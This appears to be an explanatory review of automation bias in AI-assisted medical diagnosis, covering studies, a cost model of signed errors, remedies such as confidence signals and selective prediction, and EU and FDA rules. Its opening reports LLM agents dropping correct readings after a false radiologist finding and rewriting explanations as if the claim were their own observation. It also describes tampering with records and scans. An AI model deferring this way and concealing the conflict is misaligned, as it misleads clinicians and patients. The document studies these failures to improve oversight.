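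Roy and colleagues counted only the cases that an agent had answered correctly at first, so they measured the machine equivalent of a negative consultation. The strongest model abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the false finding came from a radiologist, and in 1 of 13 when it came from the tool. The weakest model did so more than 80% of the time in both conditions.

The difference may have come from how the findings were delivered rather than from the radiologist's name. The radiologist's finding arrived as prose in the conversation, while the tool's arrived as structured data after the agent had asked for it. The models may give more weight to anything a user tells them, whoever the user quotes. Also, agents that did not call the tool never saw its false finding but still counted as having resisted it. One of the middle models called the tool in only 8 of 15 cases, although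 this problem did not change the strongest model's result.

In 16 of 18 cases, the strongest model gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false. This suggests that it largely disregarded the tool and may not have been good at spotting false results. The pilot covered only 20 cases instead of the planned 251, and all the models came from one company. The pilot gives some reason to expect that a false statement attributed to a radiologist can overturn a model's correct reading, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

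The agents' explanations matter more for clinicians than the exact rates. In one case, the strongest model first wrote that the diaphragm had its normal dome and nothing suggested over-inflated lungs. After receiving the false finding, it described over-inflated lungs and a diaphragm that had lost its dome, and noted that this agreed with the radiologist. Another LLM checked the explanations for all the abandoned answers and found almost none that mentioned a conflict with the false finding.

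A doctor who reads only the final text would take the false claim for an independent observation of the image. The doctor would then appear to have two sources for the claim, the earlier report and the model's reading of the image, when the model had only repeated the earlier report.

### Clinicians who see sound evidence and wrong output

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) used deliberately biased models to test how clinicians respond to wrong output when they also have sound evidence. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, which included each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary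 disease.

Participants judged two vignettes without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the participants also saw a heatmap on the X-ray.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy |
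|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% |

Clinicians were wrong 38.3% of the time with the biased model and 27% of the time without AI, so the biased model accounts for about 11 percentage points of the errors (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had no baseline without AI, so there is no way to tell how much the AI contributed to its much higher error rates.

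The 11-point drop in accuracy that Jabbour reported may understate the effect of a plainly wrong prediction, because a model that predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80 will sometimes be right and because the accuracy figure averages over three possible diagnoses.

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, which could easily be due to chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2). For the model biased by age, they did highlight signs unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density. But a clinician has to recognise that the highlighted area is irrelevant and then conclude that the prediction is unreliable. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

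In this experiment, the model was faulty but the inputs were sound. The clinicians were still in the same position as someone with a false record beside an intact X-ray, because the output was wrong and the evidence against it was on the screen. However, a false record may also mislead the clinician directly. Jabbour and colleagues' participants had accurate records, so even those who ignored the model had a good basis for their diagnosis.

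Clinicians have more chances to notice a fault that affects many patients, but they may still miss it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked with a diagnostic AI that became less reliable during the experiment. Afterwards, only six reported the decline unprompted, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Participants' trust in the AI fell slightly, so some may have reacted to its errors without realising that it had got worse. If a hospital relies on doctors to report a corrupted feed of images or records, the fault could continue for a long time.

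### Radiologists who read altered scans

*CT-GAN* (2019) used AI to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 60 were altered. They had no AI advice and spent about ten minutes on each scan. A cancer-screening model read the same scans.

| Scans | Patients correctly diagnosed by the radiologists | Patients correctly diagnosed by the AI |
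|---|---|---|
| Healthy, unaltered | 30 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |
| Cancer, unaltered | 29 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |
| Cancer removed | 9 of 90 readings | 4 of 30 |
| Cancer added | 1 of 90 readings | 0 of 30 |

The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of unaltered scans and 170 in 180 readings of altered ones. (*CT-GAN* gives a success rate of 95.8% for removals, but the patient counts imply 90%.) None of these errors came from automation bias, because the radiologists saw no machine output and diagnosed what the scans showed.

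The AI made nearly the same mistakes as the radiologists. If a hospital had used either to check the other, they would have agreed on almost every altered scan, and their agreement would have looked like strong confirmation.

Warning the radiologists helped a little. In a second trial with 20 scans, the three radiologists knew about the alterations and tried to identify them. Added cancers still misled them 70% of the time, and removed cancers 90%. Their accuracy was 61% at detecting additions and 39% at detecting removals, and they often suspected that genuine scans had been altered. Removals were probably harder to detect because they leave tissue that looks ordinary, while an added tumour gives the reader something to inspect. The rates are rough because the trial was so small.

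Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested an AI on mammograms altered to remove or add signs of cancer. The alterations caused the AI to misclassify 251 of the 363 images (69.1%) that it had originally classified correctly. It misclassified 42 of the 44 images with signs removed and 209 of the 319 with signs added. Five breast radiologists then viewed a mixture of real and altered images, and each detected between 29% and 71% of the altered ones.

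These radiologists had an easier task than radiologists in a clinic would have. Their answer options included "not a real mammogram," so they knew that some images might be fake, and they did not have to diagnose anyone.

The newest reader study used X-rays that AI had generated from scratch. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them fake. They first rated the images' technical quality without knowing the study's purpose. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven (41%) mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were fake, they told real from fake with about 75% accuracy on a set covering various parts of the body. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports 70% accuracy on a second set, of chest X-rays. More experienced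 radiologists were no more accurate.

Radiologists' 75% accuracy at spotting fake X-rays is of little use when fakes are rare. Hall quotes the lead researcher as saying that one in five fakes escaped detection. With equal numbers of real and fake images, 75% accuracy then implies that the radiologists also called about 30% of the real ones fake. If one X-ray in 10,000 were fake, radiologists with these error rates would miss one fake in five and wrongly suspect about 3,000 real X-rays for each fake one, so many that they would soon stop reporting their suspicions.

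Wholly generated X-rays often have overly smooth bones and unnaturally symmetrical lungs, so a suspicious reader can find clues all over the image, whereas an altered scan is genuine except in one small area. A wholly generated X-ray is also less likely than an altered one to match the patient's earlier X-rays.

### The error chain

The chance that a compromised input leads to a signed error is a product of three terms:

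$$P(\text{signed error}) = P(\text{bad input}) \times P(\text{wrong output} \mid \text{bad input}) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong output})$$

The first term, the share of inputs that are bad, is the least known. The researchers in these studies chose how many inputs to corrupt, so their results don't show how often inputs are bad in hospitals. If 1% are bad, there would be 1,000 bad inputs in 100,000 cases.

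For false records, the discharge-note result suggests a second term of about 47%, or 470 wrong drafts. The number that clinicians sign depends on the last term:

| Share of wrong drafts accepted | Where the share comes from | Signed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | Clinicians' error rate without AI in Jabbour and colleagues' study | 127 |
| 38.3% | Their error rate with the biased model | 180 |
| 80.2% | Inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment | 377 |
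| 100% | Clinicians who never check | 470 |

In the studies of ECG readings and patient messages, physicians left between about a quarter and two thirds of the errors in place, which is within this range. If the first two rows are a fair guide, automation bias adds 53 signed errors to the 127 that would have occurred anyway. Clinicians who never checked would add 343.

Automation bias can add far fewer errors when the images have been altered. In *CT-GAN*, the AI was wrong about 56 of the 60 altered scans, which would make 933 wrong drafts per 1,000. The radiologists were wrong in 94.4% of their own readings of altered scans. If their errors are independent of the AI's, radiologists who relied only on the scan would still sign about 881 of the wrong drafts. Radiologists who accepted every draft would sign all 933, so automation bias could add at most about 52 errors.

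Errors on the correct drafts offset the gain from those 52 cases. In the remaining 67 cases, the AI reaches the right answer despite the alteration, but a radiologist who checks the draft against the altered scan would wrongly "correct" about 63 of them. In total, radiologists who ignored the drafts would reach the wrong answer for about 944 of the 1,000 patients, and those who accepted every draft would do so for about 933, so automation bias makes almost no difference to the number of errors on altered images.

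These calculations combine rates from different tasks, models and clinicians, so only the broad contrast deserves much confidence. The 27% baseline is probably too low for false records, because clinicians who read a false record may make the same mistake without AI. In that case, automation bias would account for fewer of the signed errors, since more of them would have happened anyway.

Compromised inputs would also account for a small share of the wrong drafts that clinicians sign in this hypothetical hospital. If the model is wrong about 5% of the 99,000 patients with sound inputs, it writes 4,950 wrong drafts. At an acceptance rate of 38.3%, clinicians sign about 1,900 of them, more than ten times the 180 that come from false records. If only one record in 10,000 were false, the 180 would fall to about two.

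### Accidents and deliberate tampering

Multiplying average rates works reasonably well for accidental input errors, which affect easy and hard cases more or less at random, but someone who tampers with inputs can choose the case. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard. In easy cases, a bad input makes the model wrong 20% of the time, and the clinician accepts 20% of the wrong outputs. In hard cases, both figures are 80%.

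| Way of calculating or choosing | Chance that a bad input leads to a signed error |
|---|---|
| Product of the averages | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% |
| Bad inputs fall on cases at random | (0.04 + 0.64) / 2 = 34% |
| Someone picks only hard cases | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |

Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure even for accidents, because the cases that mislead the model also mislead the clinician. For deliberate tampering, the figure is too low by a factor of more than two. Tampering also changes the first term, the rate of bad inputs. An overall rate of one in 10,000 is reassuring for the average patient, but not for a patient someone has targeted.

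Planted errors can also be harder to catch than real tampering. The physicians who inserted false recommendations into discharge notes knew what would sound plausible, while someone without medical training might add a finding that makes no sense for the patient's age or symptoms. Experiments tend to remove evidence that would help readers detect tampering. Zhou and colleagues point out that radiologists normally have access to a patient's history and earlier images, but the readers in these studies judged images without either. In practice, a radiologist should question a scan if a nodule that was obvious three months earlier has disappeared without treatment.

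Whether anyone discovers the tampering depends partly on what was changed. The radiologists in *CT-GAN* thought all the patients with added cancers needed follow-up, and about a third of the added cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. A follow-up scan might reveal the mistake, though possibly after an invasive procedure. A patient whose cancer was removed from the scan may go home with a normal report, with no further test due until symptoms appear. Studies that count an added cancer and a removed cancer as one error each don't capture this difference.

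### Haste, finished reports and bad inputs together

No study on arXiv or PubMed appears to have tested tampered inputs, report-like output and time pressure in one experiment, so the claim that hurried clinicians are especially likely to sign fluent reports about corrupted data is still an inference. AuntMinnieEurope quotes an editorial on Jabbour and colleagues' study in which Khera and co-authors wrote that time pressure was likely to compound such errors. This is plausible, but the study did not vary time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues did vary it, and found that pathologists under time pressure relied more on the AI but did not have more negative consultations.

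The inference is more convincing for false records than for altered images. A clinician can catch a false record by looking carefully at the intact X-ray, which a long queue or a persuasive draft could discourage. Time pressure can hardly make things much worse when the image itself is altered, because radiologists with ten minutes per scan and no draft were already wrong about 94% of the time. Haste might still stop them from opening an older scan that would have revealed the alteration, but *CT-GAN* did not test that.

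Even for false records, the effects of format and time pressure can't simply be added. Suppose unhurried clinicians accept 30% of wrong statements in a checklist and 40% of the same statements in a full report, and haste raises the checklist figure to 40%. If the effects add up, hurried clinicians will accept 50% of the wrong statements in a full report. But the figure could be below 40% if they have no time to read the report, so they dictate their own findings, or far above 50% if they read the report and skip the X-ray.

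## Ways to reduce the bias

A useful remedy makes clinicians reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more right advice, and it takes less time than the machine saves.

How much right advice a hospital can afford to lose depends on how often the machine errs. Let *q* be the share of advice that is wrong, *a* the increase in the share of wrong advice that clinicians reject, and *b* the increase in the share of right advice that they reject. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer, rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one, and all errors are equally serious, the remedy reduces errors when

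$$q\,a > (1-q)\,b$$

Experiments with a lot of wrong advice make general scepticism look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a warning makes clinicians reject 20 percentage points more of the wrong advice and 2 points more of the right advice. Their accuracy would rise by 9 points in an experiment where half the advice is wrong, but fall by 0.9 points in a clinic where 5% is wrong.

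### A trial of nudges

Qazi and colleagues, whose earlier trial showed that AI-trained physicians did worse with flawed ChatGPT advice, have since tested a remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians each assessed six vignettes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three of them. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as both a number and a red, orange or green light.

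The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, errors in three of the six recommendations lowered scores by about 14 points, so the cues might offset roughly half of such a loss. That estimate is uncertain because the confidence interval runs from about a tenth of the loss to nearly all of it, and the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

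An average over all six cases doesn't show whether the physicians became more discerning or just more sceptical. Roughly the same difference would result if scores rose 15 points on the three flawed cases and stayed the same on the others, or if they rose 20 points on the flawed cases and fell 5 on the others. If 5% of the advice were wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 0.8 points, while the second would lower it by nearly 4.

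The two cues could also work differently. ChatGPT's overall accuracy is the same figure for every case, so it can change how much a physician trusts the recommendations in general, but only the case-specific light can show which ones to doubt. The trial tested the cues together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### When the signal is wrong

According to the registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only if it reached 100%. Even the green light came with a safety warning.

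Averaging the three models' ratings can hide a useful low rating. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 85%, and the models rate a wrong recommendation at 95%, 95% and 70%. The average is about 87%, so the light is orange despite the 70% rating. Using the lowest rating instead would turn the light red, but it would also do so for more of the correct recommendations.

A missing red light can do harm if physicians take it as a sign that they can relax. Suppose they reject half of all wrong advice when there is no signal. With the signal, they reject 80% of wrong advice marked red and 30% of the rest. If *s* is the share of wrong advice that the signal marks red, they reject

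$$0.8\,s + 0.3\,(1-s)$$

of the wrong advice in total. A signal that marks 80% of the errors raises the share they reject from 50% to 70%, but one that marks only 30% lowers it to 45%. In this example, the signal has to mark at least 40% of the errors to be better than no signal.

The three models may have caught errors more easily in the trial than they would in a clinic, because the researchers planted the errors. In a clinic, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, and GPT-5.1, one of the three models, may miss the kinds of mistakes that ChatGPT makes. The other two may also miss some of them.

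All three could also be wrong because they read the same false record. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested how misleading statements in a prompt affect LLMs. When the statements appeared to come from an authority, the models' stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A confidence signal may therefore fail to warn the physician of a wrong answer if someone has added a false finding to the patient's record under a radiologist's name.

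Even accurate probabilities don't guarantee good decisions. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and still did worse when these were in the middle of the range. Displaying uncertainty helps only if it prompts readers to look for other evidence, and a light labeled "check this" may be easier to act on than a figure of 55%.

### Training

Training can teach clinicians which kinds of mistake to expect, such as an invented finding or a confident answer about an unusual patient, and it adds no time to each case. But it did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. Neither that trial nor their second included an untrained group, so nobody knows how much the training helped.

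Neither general knowledge of how AI fails nor an overall accuracy figure identifies the wrong draft among twenty good ones. Practice on specific errors might help more. In *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (2026), Sebastian Casu, a physician and co-founder of a company that sells AI software to pathologists, recommends exercises with cases where the AI is demonstrably wrong. Medical schools have begun to try similar ideas. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked with a chatbot.

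If most practice cases in a training exercise contain machine errors, clinicians might overestimate how often the machine is wrong and reject too much good advice at work. A course could avoid this by including many correct outputs and scoring participants separately on how they handle correct and incorrect advice.

### Recording one's own judgement first

Clinicians can record their own judgement before opening the machine's draft. A radiologist who has written down "possible fracture" must then notice and resolve a conflict if the draft says "no fracture." Without that first step, the radiologist may never form an opinion about the bones. Casu calls this a "plausible strategy," which is a fair description because asking for the clinician's judgement first has not reliably reduced errors in the experiments on the order of presentation.

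People, especially beginners, can still give up a correct judgement after recording it, so recording one first does not fully prevent automation bias. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's verdict and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 and fell by 9.6. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's verdict, so these figures don't show whether accuracy would have fallen further if they had seen the verdict first.

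Recording a first judgement also lets a hospital see what the machine changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed the category, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as they cited trusting the AI more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. Residents may not know exactly why they changed their minds, but their reasons help distinguish those who used the AI well, by looking again and finding a missed spot, from those who became more certain without new evidence.

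The main drawback of recording findings before reading the draft is the time it takes. In Acosta and colleagues' pilot, AI drafts saved 138 seconds per chest CT report, so a radiologist could take 30 seconds to record the main findings first and still save time. For the X-rays in Huang and colleagues' study, drafts saved only 29 seconds, which the same step would use up. Hospitals could ask for a first judgement only on the few findings that would be dangerous to miss, such as a collapsed lung, but the radiologist would then have no independent record of anything else in the draft.

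### Forced pauses

Software can also make the clinician wait before accepting an output. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick response and give the person a chance to think. Cognitive forcing in medicine goes back at least to a 2003 paper by Pat Croskerry. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that forcing functions can reduce overreliance on AI. No published experiment appears to have tested a forced pause on its own with clinicians reading AI output.

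A pause could work by reducing the extra time a check takes rather than by making people more thoughtful. In the earlier example, a two-minute check was worth 2.4 minutes, but the queue made each minute count as 1.5, so the check counted as 3 minutes and the radiologist skipped it. If the software prevents signing for the first 30 seconds, the check adds only 90 seconds, which count as 2.25 minutes, so it is worth doing.

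The same 30-second pause also lengthens the queue and could add 20 minutes to the radiologist's work over 40 reports. If the longer queue makes each minute count as more than 1.6 minutes, the remaining 90 seconds count as more than 2.4 minutes, and the radiologist goes back to skipping the check. The radiologist can also spend the pause answering a message. Pausing only on drafts with a red signal would add less time, but the pause's value would then depend on the signal.

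### Withholding doubtful output

To avoid misleading clinicians with wrong advice, software could hide its low-confidence advice, an approach called selective prediction. Researchers have usually estimated its benefits by assuming that clinicians who receive no advice on a case will do as well as if they had no AI at all. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025).

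The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them. They worked on three cases alone and then on six with an AI that gave a separate prediction for each condition. Half of those six included at least one prediction that the researchers considered potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the software replaced the potentially harmful ones with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers decisions about the conditions for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

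| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Treated a condition the patient did not have | Left a condition untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Message that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians left conditions untreated just as often as when they saw wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent. The predictions still on the screen may also have made clinicians think more readily of those conditions. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the condition was present or absent, so a simple explanation was evidently not enough.

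Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice, and by only 2 among those who had. Experience may teach clinicians to interpret a missing prediction correctly. But the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

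The experiment probably shows selective prediction at its best, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide. Real software has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, so it will show some mistakes that it rated as certain. Clinicians who know that the software hides doubtful output may trust those mistakes more.

Withholding an uncertain finding would be particularly risky in a draft report. If the model is unsure about a fracture and leaves out the sentence on bones, the draft looks the same as one for a patient with normal bones. It would be safer to leave a visible blank, such as "Bones: radiologist to complete," and have the software block signing until someone fills it in. This would combine selective prediction with a first judgement by the radiologist, but only where the model was unsure.

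### Proofreading programs

A second program can check a report before or after the clinician signs it. It doesn't get tired, and it can compare every statement with every other in a few seconds. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on 95,582 radiology reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Although junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior ones had reviewed them, 4.6% contained at least one error detectable from the text alone, such as the wrong side of the body or a conclusion that contradicted the findings.

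The best model, Qwen3, flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and about one in ten of its alarms was false. On a set of 300 reports that all contained errors, it did much better than three radiologists who also worked from the text:

| Reader | Errors correctly identified (of 335) | Average time per report |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 320 (96%) | 5.8 seconds |
| Radiologist with 10 years' experience | 223 (67%) | 55.8 seconds |
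| Radiologist with 6 years' experience | 178 (53%) | 61.2 seconds |
| Radiologist with 3 years' experience | 152 (45%) | 67.8 seconds |

The comparison may make the radiologists look worse than they were, because an error counted as correctly identified only if the reader also chose the right category for it out of five. Still, the results suggest that proofreading programs can take over a tedious job without adding much time. A radiologist would need to respond only to the flagged reports, which were about 5% of all reports in this hospital.

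A proofreader that checks only the text can't tell whether the report matches the image. A draft that says "lungs clear" in its findings and "no acute disease" in its conclusion is consistent even if the X-ray shows a large tumour. Wang and colleagues' category of "omission" covered only mismatches between the findings and the conclusion. Their study used reports written by people, who make slips such as typing "left" for "right." An LLM that has misread an image may well repeat its mistake throughout the draft, and a text-only check would then miss it.

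A program that checks a report's wording could even increase automation bias when it finds no errors. A radiologist who sees "no errors found" may take it as a second opinion on the patient, although the program checked only the text. The message should instead read "text consistent, image not checked."

Giving the proofreading model the X-ray as well would help only if it used the image. If it reads the draft first, it might simply follow the text, as GPT-5 did in the experiment by Restrepo and colleagues. It might be better to have a separate model describe the image before seeing the draft or the record, much as a clinician can record their own judgement first, and then have software list the disagreements. This would still miss a tampered image, which would probably mislead both models.

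### Rules in Europe and the United States

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that the people overseeing the system be able to remain aware of that tendency, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer should have.

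These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July. The high-risk rules will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Developers can keep selling any device model that was lawfully on the market before then without meeting the new rules, unless they significantly change its design. Some hospitals may therefore be using software outside these rules well after 2028.

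MedTech Europe, the device makers' industry group, had wanted a larger change. It asked lawmakers to put the AI requirements into the existing medical device laws instead (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Lawmakers did something similar for machinery but not for medical devices. A separate duty to support staff's understanding of AI survived in a weaker form, which, as Cuatrecasas notes, doesn't require anyone to reach a particular level.

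The FDA considers automation bias when deciding which software to regulate. Under US law, decision-support software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria.

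In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Failing makes the software a device under the FDA's oversight but doesn't ban it. In the agency's example, it would not generally enforce the device rules for a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events, but it would if the program predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

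The FDA states flatly that automation bias increases in urgent situations, but it cites only a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings, and experiments with clinicians have given more mixed results. The precaution is still reasonable, since a doctor with no time to check can't be much of a safeguard, whether or not haste makes the doctor more deferential. It is harder to say where the precaution applies, because the agency has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

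The FDA's guidance considers how urgent a decision is, but not how many cases a reader has to get through. A radiologist with 40 routine X-rays to read in an hour may have no urgent cases and still have too little time to check the drafts. This gap matters less for drafts based on images, because software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion and is therefore a device regardless of urgency. It matters more for software that works only from text. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for a program that turns a radiologist's own written findings into a proposed summary with a diagnosis, provided that the program meets the other criteria and a professional reviews and finalises the result.

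The FDA recommends that software alert users to missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. These alerts could catch a blank field or an impossible blood pressure, but not a believable sentence in the wrong patient's record.

### Protected time or audits

Both sets of rules depend on a person who can check the output, but neither specifies a minimum time for the check. Van de Sande and colleagues list time among the things a reviewer must have, and hospitals could guarantee it by limiting how many drafts a clinician signs in an hour. This would be expensive. If a radiologist who reads 40 X-rays an hour spent two more minutes on each, they would read only about 17, and the hospital would need more than twice as many radiologist hours for the same number of X-rays.

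It is also uncertain how much the extra time would improve safety. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their pathology experiment may have been too small to show whether a countdown makes experts give up correct answers more often. No experiment has shown that clinicians with protected time catch many more of the errors in machine-written reports. They might use the time to check the image or just to reread the draft.

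Price's long-term proposal is to test some AI for use with little supervision and have experts audit random samples of its output. Suppose a hospital's model drafts 100,000 reports a year, and one in 1,000 contains a severe error. If radiologists review every draft for two minutes and catch 30% of the severe errors, they prevent 30 of them in about 3,300 hours. An audit of 3,000 random reports, at five minutes each, takes 250 hours and has a 95% chance of including at least one severe error:

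$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

The audit is far cheaper, but it would find only about three of the 100 severe errors, perhaps after the patients had gone home. It is more useful for detecting a rise in the error rate. If a software update raised the rate of severe errors to five in 1,000, the auditors would find about 15 instead of three, and the hospital would know something had gone wrong. Individual radiologists might not notice, because each would see very few of these errors. The auditors should read the image before they see the draft, or they may accept the same mistakes.

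The hospital could also spend the 3,083 hours it saves on fewer cases. At ten minutes each, radiologists could review about 18,500 reports and leave the rest unreviewed. If the longer review catches 70% of severe errors, the selected reports must contain at least 43% of all severe errors for this policy to prevent more of them than a quick review of every report. A random selection would contain 18.5%.

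The choice between protected time and automation depends largely on whether hospitals can tell in advance which drafts are risky. The model's confidence is a poor way to identify them if it is just as high when a false record has led to an error. Hospitals could also select drafts by how much harm a mistake would do, or by whether the draft disagrees with an independent reading of the image or conflicts with the patient's earlier scans. They could test any such rule on past cases with known outcomes before letting the machine work alone.

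Until a rule passes that test for a particular task, a hospital has no good basis for removing the reviewer. Where clinicians still sign every draft, audits can show whether the clinicians' review reduces errors. An auditor can compare the machine's draft and the signed report with an independent reading, then count how often the clinician corrected the draft and how often they made it worse.
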